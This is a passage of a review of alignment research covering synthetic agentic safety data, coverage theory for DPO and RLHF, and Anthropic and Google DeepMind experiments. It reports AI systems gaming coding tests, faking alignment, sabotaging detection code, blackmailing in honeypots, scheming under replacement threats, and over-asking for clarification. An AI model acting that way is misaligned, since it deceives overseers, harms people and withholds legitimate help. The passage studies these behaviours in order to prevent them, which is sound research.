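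A language model can replace real software in an environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes each world in one text file, and the model simulates the results of the agent's actions. The file includes rules the agent can't see and has to discover. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space but doesn't mention that active projects and files without backups should stay.

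To make the conflicts harder, one model writes a scenario, another attempts it, and the first revises the scenario until the attempt fails. This loop could produce unfair tricks, so two experts check that each hidden requirement is one the agent can discover and most people would expect. The team built these scenarios for testing, but training pipelines could use the same loop.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the successor to *AgentDoG* from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, builds each conflict from one of 15 risk sources, one of 21 failure modes and one of 11 kinds of harm, which makes 3,465 possible combinations. A planner sketches the user's task, the tools, the steps and the point where the risk enters. The generator can turn the same sketch into a safe or an unsafe trajectory, so the two differ mainly in how the agent handles the risk. A program checks the format of the tool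 calls, and a model checks that the agent's behavior supports the label.

*RePolicy* (2026) describes varying the files, web addresses, numbers and interaction lengths, then removing near-duplicates and trajectories with unsupported labels. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes making requests ambiguous, adding distracting tools and altering the tools' output while preserving a known correct answer. These variations make the agent's work less predictable, but they don't by themselves create a conflict between the task and anyone's interests.

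The final check can create bad incentives when it supplies an RL reward. For tasks where the environment contains a malicious instruction, AgentDoG 1.5's reward is

0.25US + 0.25S + 0.5U,

where U measures success at the task and S measures safety. An agent that does both perfectly earns 1. An agent that stays safe but abandons the task earns 0.25, while one that finishes the task and also obeys the malicious instruction earns 0.5. The formula discourages excessive refusal, but when an agent can't manage both, it favors finishing the task over staying safe.

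### What agentic safety data adds

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a gap between how models behave in chat and how they behave as agents. In one test, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused around 90% or more of the harmful requests for information. On AgentHarm, where models have tools, GPT-4o-mini refused only 18% of the harmful tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 9%. The two tests contain different requests, so tools may not explain the whole difference. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a better comparison by using identical prompts and policies with and without tools. Some models that obeyed the policies in text broke them when they had tools.

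To generate training data, Zhang and colleagues collected 240 chains of one to five abstract actions that a harmful activity might involve, such as searching the web and then managing files. They built several interchangeable tools for each action. A chain of four actions with three tools each has 81 versions. Replacing one search engine with another hardly changes the situation, so the number of chains is a better guide to the data's variety than the number of versions.

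A model wrote both harmful and innocent requests from the same tool chains, which makes it harder for a student model to judge a request by its tools alone. The pipeline then ran each request through a model that rarely refuses, to find requests that lacked the information needed to carry them out. The final dataset had 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from public tool-use datasets.

Training on the dataset raised the refusal rate for AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 0% to 79.5% for Ministral 8B and from 21.6% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Refusals of harmless tasks rose to 2.8% for Ministral and 5.7% for Qwen. When the team removed the innocent requests from Qwen's training data, its score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%. When they removed the harmful requests instead, it lost most of the safety gain. The dataset therefore needs both kinds of request, but the team didn't test whether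 240 chains work better than 24, so the result isn't direct evidence that diversity helps.

AgentHarm's harmful tasks are also explicit. *AgentBoundary* (2026) covers harder cases, with 2,787 families of related tasks that test whether agents recognize what their actions will do. No tested system consistently combined a high completion rate for authorized work with reliable blocking of hidden harm.

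The AgentDoG 1.5 team compared four versions of a small Qwen model. Higher is better in every column except the first.

| Training data | Harm score (AgentHarm) | Safe behavior (Agent-SafetyBench) | Ordinary tasks (AgentDojo) | Ordinary tasks (AgentDyn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.5% | 34.4% | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary tool use | 45.6% | 49.3% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary tool use and unfiltered safety data | 31.9% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 6.1% |
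| Ordinary tool use and filtered safety data | 20.3% | 53.2% | 42.5% | 6.1% |

Filtering removed about 12% of the safety examples and made the rest more effective. On Agent-SafetyBench, most of the gain came from tool-use data unrelated to safety.

The model completed only 6.1% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, a severe drop from 49.4%. The attack success rate also fell, from 12.1% to 1.0%, but an agent that rarely finishes a task has fewer chances to do harm. The team emphasizes that filtering preserves function-calling ability better, and accuracy on a separate test of that skill rose from 76.0% to 81.1%.

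The evidence also comes mostly from one kind of agent. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that they mainly train agents whose tools have explicit names and arguments. An agent that controls a computer by clicking on the screen lacks these cues, because the same click can open a menu or confirm a payment.

### Combining scenario factors and checking realism

Two test suites show in detail how to combine the parts of an agentic scenario. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) starts from four kinds of misbehavior, ten kinds of long-term goal that an agent might pursue in secret, and 935 combinations of tool categories. These allow 37,400 different combinations, so the 400 scenarios in the final set can cover at most about 1% of them.

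Each scenario then has four settings:

- whether the agent has a long-term goal
- whether it faces pressure, such as a threat of replacement
- whether it gets no hint, a light hint or a detailed hint about pursuing the goal
- whether anyone monitors nothing, its actions, or its actions and reasoning

If the first two settings are either on or off, one scenario has up to 36 versions, though those with hints but no goal make little sense. Changing one setting at a time shows which condition alters the agent's behavior. Training on these versions could teach a student model which details matter.

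Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it. That suits a stress test, but a training set of only such scenarios might teach a student to suspect every task. The developer could add versions of the same scenarios without a conflict, where the right response is to do the work.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) instead sets a quota for each of 16 risk types. Experts wrote seven scenarios per type, and a model expanded each set of seven into 100 candidates. The pipeline kept 60 of these, limiting how many could share a domain, theme or pattern of tool use. With the seven originals, this gives 67 scenarios per type, or 1,072 in total.

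In one scenario, an agent manages building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the source records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. Over three turns, a simulated user mentions a deadline, discourages a full review and then asks for the permit update, which would look like a routine request on its own. In the published example, the agent reads the contradictory record on the first turn but closes the permit on the third.

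Ratings can show whether such scenarios are believable, but an average may hide the most important problem. A language model gave 200 SchemeArena scenarios an average of 3.21 out of 4 for realism. When people rated 40 of them, the agents' roles scored 3.88, but solvability scored 2.70 and the suitability of the tools 2.93. Low solvability is serious because the design assumes that an agent can finish the task honestly. If it can't, training may teach the agent to give up or cheat.

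Petrova and Burden's 100 human-rated scenarios averaged 4.10 out of 5 for "overall realism". That average includes ratings for clarity and relevance, which a contrived scenario can also have. The scenarios scored lower on plausibility (3.86) and naturalness (3.91), which are closer to realism.

### When safety training covers only chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., Anthropic, November 2025) tested what happens when safety training leaves out agentic situations. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible. One cheat made the test program exit early and report success.

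The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also started to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. When the team had it work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well on chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, so testing only in chat would have missed the problem. More varied safety training was effective, as was preventing the model from cheating during RL. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable also worked. It reduced misaligned behavior by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated.

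The third remedy added no new safety situations, so a lack of coverage can't fully explain the misbehavior. The misbehavior also depended on what the model learned about the meaning of cheating. The team deliberately taught the model about the cheats, so these rates aren't estimates of how often the problem would arise in normal development. But the contrast between chat and agentic tasks fits Anthropic's later explanation of Claude 4's behavior in honeypot evaluations.

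## Coverage conditions in the theory of preference learning

Even when alignment data includes the right situations, it may rarely or never include the best responses to them. Preference-learning theory gives conditions on the data that guarantee a nearly optimal model. These conditions help explain why some training methods work better on narrow data than others.

### Policies, rewards and DPO

The theory treats a language model as a policy π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after SFT. A reward r(x, y) measures how good a response is, but the learner only gets labels saying which of two responses is better. Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which y₁ beats y₂ with probability

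1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

A response whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73% of the time. The goal is to maximize

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the same kind of objective that sharpens a model's output when raters favor familiar text. The best policy is π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the labeled pairs. The policy then writes new responses, and training raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by rearranging the formula for π*:

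r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Every policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO adjusts the policy until its implied rewards predict the labels. DPO is an offline method because it uses only the responses already in the dataset. RLHF is online because the policy keeps generating new responses, even if all the human labels came from a fixed dataset.

### The coverage coefficient

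Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk has three possible responses. A deletes the audit log, B refuses the whole task, and C frees space elsewhere and asks about the log. The reference policy, which also generated the data, gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If β is 0.1 and the rewards are 0, 0.23 and 0.66, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of a response and the data's probability of it:

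C = max over y of π*(y|x) / μ(y|x),

where μ is the distribution of responses in the data. The ratios for A, B and C are 0.11, 1.1 and 80, so the coefficient is 80.

This number limits how much a reward model's average squared error can grow when the policy changes. Suppose the error on the data is 0.01. All of it could come from an error of 1 on response C, which makes up 1% of the data. Under the target policy, which chooses C 80% of the time, the average squared error would then be 0.8, or 80 times as large.

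If the data never contained C, the coefficient would be infinite. Labels that compare A with B are equally consistent with C being the best response or the worst, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which is true unless the model could infer C's value from what C has in common with A and B.

Now suppose a later round of data collection samples the three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

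| | Original data | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient | 80 | 2.7 |
| Pairs containing C, out of 500 | 10 | 255 |
| Pairs comparing C with A or B, out of 500 | 10 | 210 |

In the later round, the chance that neither response in a pair is C is 0.7², or 49%, so about 255 of the 500 pairs contain at least one C. About 45 of those contain C twice, so they don't compare it with A or B.

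The extra comparisons matter because labels are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C beats A only 66% of the time. With ten comparisons, C has roughly a one-in-four chance of not winning a majority, but with 210 it almost certainly wins one.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, where researchers also call the coefficient concentrability. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines a related quantity, coverability, as the best coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all policies at once. With three possible responses and no restriction on the policy, coverability is 3, and a dataset reaches it by containing each response equally often. Language models have far too many possible responses for an equal split, so theorists have to ask which policies the data needs to cover.

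### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers. Global coverage requires that the ratio not exceed some constant for any possible policy. One possible policy always gives the rarest response, so the constant must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability, or 100 in the original data. This condition is extremely demanding for real text, because a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

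Local coverage applies only to policies within a KL ball, meaning those whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below a limit. In the example, with a limit of 1, C's probability can rise to at most about 36%, so the coefficient is about 36 instead of 100.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the best possible J is at most proportional to

(global coefficient) × √(average squared error of the implied reward on the data).

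The guarantee for online RLHF uses the local coefficient instead of the global one, and its error term is the reward model's error. Because the local coefficient is never larger than the global one, the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good.

The difference comes from how RLHF and DPO control the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. This divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so measuring it requires sampling from the policy as it changes. RLHF does this and penalizes responses that have become much more likely than they were under the reference policy. DPO compares the two policies only on responses in the dataset.

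In a version of their counterexample, the reference policy gives C a probability of zero, so the data compares only A with B. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B. Starting from a policy with exactly the right ratio, we can multiply both probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to C without changing the loss. But the KL divergence becomes infinite, and J becomes minus infinity, because the policy now gives a response that the reference policy never would.

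The proof holds even when the implied reward is accurate on the data. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implied rewards for A and B can move 9.5% of the probability to C. The best policy for RLHF multiplies the reference probability by e^(r/β). Since C's reference probability is zero, its probability stays at zero for any finite reward.

The loss is infinite only because the reference probability of C is exactly zero. Real language models give almost every text some probability. If the reference probability of C were 10⁻¹², giving C a probability of 10% would add about 2.5 to the KL divergence and, with β = 0.1, lower J by only 0.25. The damage would then depend mainly on how bad C was.

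The comparison also assumes that the reward model's scores in RLHF are bounded, but makes no such assumption about DPO's implied reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, their counterexample would also apply to RLHF. They argue that it is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural bound.

Even with bounded rewards, the local guarantee can be weak. If scores run from −1 to 1 and β is 0.05, the theorem allows a KL divergence of up to 40. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar local condition, notes that limiting the KL divergence doesn't guarantee a bounded ratio. For instance, a policy with a divergence of 1 could make a response more than 20,000 times as likely as before if its new probability were about 10%.

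Song and colleagues propose a practical remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates that penalty from fresh, unlabeled responses. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with two small Pythia models.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
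| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The unlabeled responses carry no information about which response is better, so the gain must come from keeping the policy closer to what the data covers. HyPO still had a lower win rate than full online RLHF, and Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may not explain all of RLHF's advantage. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the Llama model that both methods started from scored 8.10.

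### When a model can infer the value of an unseen response

Earlier work found that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data. The lost probability must go to responses outside the data, which can be useful or harmful.

Song and colleagues give an example in which responses share features. Suppose three responses lie along a line, and the reward rises steadily from one end to the other. The data compares only the response at the low end with the one in the middle. A model that assumes a linear reward can infer that the unseen response at the high end is better still, so both training methods should raise its probability. (The rewards printed in the paper run the other way, which would make the unseen response the worst, but reversing them gives the stated result.)

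They also simulated 100 responses described by 16 features, with preference data on only 50 of them. Both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second simulation, 500 responses had no features in common. DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but this time the labels contained no information about them.

For alignment data, this means a dataset needs enough variation for the model to learn which features make a response good, but it needn't contain every good response word for word. If every cautious response in the data is also a refusal, the model can't learn the value of caution separately from the value of refusing from the labels, so it has no sound basis for judging response C.

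### How each on-policy batch can improve the next

The worked example assumed that C became more common in a later round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when training itself produces this increase. In on-policy DPO, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a labeler picks the better one, and a DPO update produces the policy that writes the next batch.

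If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target. It therefore produces the target's preferred responses more often, which makes the next batch more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

Their proof assumes:

- a fixed distribution of prompts
- Bradley–Terry preferences with exact labels, meaning that the labeler follows the true preference probabilities
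- a policy whose adjustable part is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that can represent the target policy
- enough variation in the target's responses to estimate every feature's weight
- a mild condition on how coverage changes with distance from the target

Some analyses measure coverage by how much the responses vary in a given set of features. The resulting coefficient is never larger than the maximum probability ratio and can be much smaller, because different responses can provide information about the same feature.

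Ignoring constants, the squared distance from the target after a batch of n pairs is about C(d)/n, where d is the distance before the batch and C(d) is the worst coverage coefficient at that distance. C(d) can be as large as e^(2d). At that maximum, with a starting distance of 5 and 22,000 pairs per batch, the distance falls to about 1 after the first batch, 0.018 after the second, and 0.007 after the third. If all 66,000 pairs had come from the initial policy, the distance would be about 0.58, and reaching 0.007 would take roughly 470 million pairs.

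More generally, to get within a distance ε of the target, the number of pairs must be at least proportional to C/ε² in the worst case if they all come from the initial policy. On-policy DPO needs a number on the order of

R²/ε² + C ln(R/ε),

where R limits the size of the feature weights and C is the initial coefficient. Kim and colleagues describe the difference as exponential. That applies to the factor multiplying C, which falls from 1/ε² to a logarithm. The total still grows with 1/ε², but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies that term.

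Their experiments agree with the prediction. On the Reddit summarization task, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data leveled off or got worse after one pass. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes over one dataset | 41.3% |
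| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

However, the on-policy model was trained on new labeled pairs in every round, while the off-policy model reused the same ones, so some of the gain may come from having more labels. A fairer baseline would sample an equal number of new pairs from the initial policy. The experiments also measure win rates and reward scores but not coverage, so they don't directly test the proposed mechanism.

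On-policy training can also eliminate the variety it needs. Kim and colleagues point out that REBEL, which learns from differences in reward scores, measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, so the effect of the reward compounds if each update reaches its optimum. In the worked example, C would have more than 99.99% of the probability after three rounds, and nearly every new pair would contain C twice. In their chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that corrects for the compounding was still improving in the fifth round, at 44.1%. The difference is small but consistent with the theory.

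### Penalizing responses the data barely covers

A developer who can't collect new labels can make the method more cautious about poorly covered responses, which researchers call pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual KL penalty is too weak for this. Their alternative, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a response becomes far more likely than under the reference policy.

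Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO uses ln z in its loss, and χPO replaces it with z + ln z, which adds a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With both penalties, the limit is on the order of 21 times.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of n pairs. A safe response with a reward of 0.5 has a probability of one half. Two rare responses, Left and Right, each have a probability of 1/(2n). One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which. All other responses have a reward of 0.

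With 100 pairs, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner may then choose the wrong reward function, because both fit the data equally well. Suppose Left is the good response but the learner chooses the reward function that favors Right. With β = 0.05, DPO's policy gives Right 99.5% of the time, even though Right's true reward is 0. It gives the safe response, which the data covers well, less than 1% of the time. χPO's policy gives the safe response about 95% of the time and Right about 5%. χPO can't identify Left as the best response, because the data doesn't contain that information, but it avoids most of the loss caused by choosing the wrong reward function.

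The χPO theorem generalizes this idea. The number of pairs χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data covers that policy, rather than every policy χPO might consider. The theorem measures coverage by the average ratio, which is 64 in the original worked example, instead of the largest ratio, which is 80. The developer would need to know this average to choose the best β, but it is unknown in practice.

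In tests on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO had little advantage at ordinary settings but was much more stable under heavy training or a weak penalty.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

A later paper, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the case for extra pessimism. It proves that a learner can use its reward estimates without a special correction and still need only coverage of the best policy. The proof relies on the KL penalty to keep every candidate for the best policy within a bounded ratio of the reference policy, but with β = 0.05 that bound is the same factor of 485 million.

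The two papers also define success differently. Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the score and keep β fixed. Huang and colleagues compare average reward without the penalty, which requires β to shrink as the learner gets closer to the best reward. The results are therefore compatible, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee is most useful when β is fairly large.

The coverage a learner needs also depends on the type of preference. The Bradley–Terry model rules out circular preferences, but people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that when such preferences are possible, covering a best policy is not enough for any offline method. The learner also needs information about the responses that might beat that policy's responses.

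### Missing prompts, rare responses and labels

Most of these theorems assume that training and use draw prompts from the same distribution. If they don't, the ratio for a prompt and response together has two factors:

(prompt's share of use / its share of training) × (target probability of the response / data probability of the response).

Suppose a situation makes up 1% of use but only 0.1% of training prompts, a ratio of 10. Even if on-policy sampling reduces the response coefficient to 2.7, the combined ratio is 27. If the situation never appears in training, the ratio is infinite no matter how varied the responses to other prompts are. Claude 4's harmlessness training had this problem. Sampling more on-policy responses in its chat environments could not have supplied the missing agentic situations.

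Some papers do address prompts. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) assumes that the data meet a coverage condition meant to ensure that the reward model generalizes to unseen prompts as well as unseen responses. The training method does not ensure that the data meet this condition.

Kim and colleagues go further with a sampling plan that chooses the combinations of prompts and responses that would reduce uncertainty most. Half of the data comes from this plan and half from the current policy. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the initial coverage. But the algorithm requires a known list of prompts and calculations over the possible responses to each one. It can't include situations missing from the list, and their experiments don't test the algorithm.

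The coverage condition is harder to meet for agents because each action affects what the agent sees next. In Xie and colleagues' multi-step setting, the data has to cover the combinations of states and actions that a policy reaches. An agent that learns to compress backups instead of deleting the log may encounter a corrupted archive, which never occurred in data from agents that deleted the log.

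On-policy sampling may also never find a very rare response. If the initial policy gives the best response a probability of one in a million, a batch of 10,000 pairs has a 2% chance of containing it. Kim and colleagues' theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a first batch large enough for the initial coverage coefficient.

Adding responses from another source can improve coverage. In the worked example, C makes up 15.5% of an equal mixture of the original data and the later round, which gives a coefficient of 5.2. The added responses could also come from a second generator, a human writer or a prompt that explicitly asks for the missing behavior, provided they are labeled correctly.

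Better coverage can't correct a labeler's systematic mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that with an inexact labeler, the policy learns the labeler's preferences instead of the true ones. Suppose the labeler always prefers refusal to asking about the log. On-policy training would then make refusal more common and could reduce C's share from 1% to 0.5%. Coverage of the labeler's preferred policy would improve, but the coefficient for the policy the developer wanted would rise from 80 to 160.

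## Whether wider coverage makes behaviour robust on unusual inputs

The theory guarantees nothing about situations missing from the training data, unless a model can infer the right behavior from other situations. Only experiments can show how well real models do this. Anthropic has published the most detailed experiments, which began as an attempt to find out why Claude 4 blackmailed fictional engineers in honeypot evaluations.

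### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behavior, or training on skills such as coding might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers now attribute most of the misalignment to gaps in coverage. One piece of evidence is that further RL reduced misalignment rather than increasing it. This is stronger evidence against accidental rewards as the cause than against side effects of skills training, because those runs used only environments that target harmlessness.

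If a model falls back on pretraining where its alignment data has gaps, what it has read about AI should affect how it behaves there. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage scenario when they gave the assistant a random name instead of "Claude". They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution. The stories didn't target blackmail or the other honeypots, but misalignment on the honeypots fell significantly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that documents about AI changed how often base models gave misaligned answers, and that the changes were consistently larger when the documents came later in training.

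### Training on near-copies of the test

The team first tried training on the test situation itself. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and a judge model removed the transcripts in which the assistant acted unethically. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced average misalignment across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF training worked even less well.

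Next, the team changed the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt during sampling and deleting it before training. The best instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting responses explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had simply not chosen it. Misalignment fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

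Both sets of responses were to scenarios that closely resembled the test, so coverage of the situation can't account for the difference either. The explanations had to appear in the responses because the team had turned off the model's private reasoning for these datasets.

A low score after this kind of training is also poor evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the near-copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, but the team saw the same pattern in its experiments. Training on near-copies lowered the honeypot scores without improving results on a broader automated audit.

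### Advice for people facing a dilemma

The most efficient dataset moved the dilemma from the assistant to the user. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to act more widely without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. The pipeline has six steps:

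1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the transcript alongside the relevant section and rewrite the response to fit it better.

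Anthropic used Sonnet 4 for this work because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior the team wanted to remove. The table compares the resulting dataset with the near-copies.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Near-copies, ordinary responses (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | About 3% |
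| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning (about 85 million) | About 1% |
| Difficult advice (3 million) | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The 1% figure for difficult advice comes from the team's statement that step 6 makes a 19-fold difference; elsewhere they describe the rate as zero. Either way, 3 million tokens of advice did about as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

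Without step 6, the model was trained on the same range of dilemmas but improved by only three points, so varied prompts helped little until the responses were good enough. Step 4, which made the prompts more natural and less repetitive, had no detectable effect. This isn't strong evidence against varied wording, because a rate of 1% leaves almost no room for improvement.

The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, ahead of the original Sonnet 4 and models trained on near-copy datasets of either size. Advice may have transferred better because it taught reasons that apply in many situations. But the scenarios drew on many parts of the constitution, so a wider range of principles could also have contributed. The team didn't separate these explanations.

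### Adding tools that the task doesn't need

In one of its experiments, Anthropic isolated the variety of the situations by adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of its chat environments. All the RL runs started from the same early version of a model. Most of the original environments consisted of a harmful request with a brief system prompt or none. Some of the new system prompts were meant to describe circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. The tools were never useful, and a human was always present in the conversation.

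The clearest evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* that diversity helps comes from an experiment that added variety in format rather than topic. Honeypot scores improved faster, and better-written demonstrations can't explain this because the model generated its own responses in every run. However, the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, and the new prompts probably made some requests harder to judge as well as more varied. The gain also looks modest compared with the effect of rewriting the responses.

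Anthropic built the training data, trained its own models and designed the tests, so outside researchers need to confirm these findings. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results and that their tests can't rule out failures in other scenarios. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports concerning behavior in new simulated deployments, after models improved on the original blackmail tests.

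### A similar experiment on Gemini

Another company has adapted the method. For Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), an interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn requests for difficult advice. They then tested it in four unfamiliar settings:

- playing a therapist to a client whose delusions escalate
- using tools under pressure to break a constraint
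- facing a threat to its own autonomy
- talking for five turns to an auditor that adapts its tactics

The chat data improved behaviour in all four, with gains the team describes as mild to significant. So narrow data can generalise to very different inputs in a second family of models too.

The gaps in the data did cause other problems. The synthetic examples contained no tool calls, and some models got worse at using tools. On a safety test, a model that can no longer call a tool can look like one that has refused to misuse it. Another dataset was supposed to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Each example looked sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

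The team's explanation is that the data only showed situations where the behavior was appropriate. If every example has the form "in situation X, do Y", a model can fit the data by always doing Y. Developers therefore also have to include ordinary situations that don't call for the behavior. The Google DeepMind team found that mixing in ordinary chat data helped a lot.

The therapist test comes closest to measuring honesty in an unfamiliar setting. The team suspected that the model agreed with delusions because too many training responses opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those examples reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of responses but left the delusion score about the same. So a repeated pattern in the data can carry over to the model without causing a failure that seems related to it.

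### Identical chats, different values

In the cheese experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues trained two models on the same chats, changing only the documents each was trained on beforehand. One model learned to value affordability and the other to value American things. Any coverage score for the chats would be the same for both models, so it couldn't predict which value either one would apply to art or politics.

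Coverage alone therefore doesn't fully explain robustness, but it still matters. Chats about expensive American cheese and cheap French cheese would have separated the two values. However, a developer has to think of the competing explanation before knowing which examples to add, and real behaviour has many more possible explanations than a preference for cream cheese.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment. The fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations, but in the test the model managed a company's email and could discover that it might be replaced. The comparison method trained the model on responses with written-out reasoning, but not on documents.

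| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of misalignment | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Documents reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed for the same result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with the largest amount of data, conversations with written reasoning brought Qwen3 close to zero without any documents. More demonstrations could therefore make up for the missing documents, at least on this test.

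A further experiment compared explaining rules with widening their coverage. The team wrote a specification with five rules, then made two longer versions of equal length. One explained the reasons for each rule, and the other split each rule into many more specific ones. Both led to less misalignment than the original. The explanations worked better against one error, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify harm. With Qwen2.5, the rate of this error fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. With Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% and 2% respectively.

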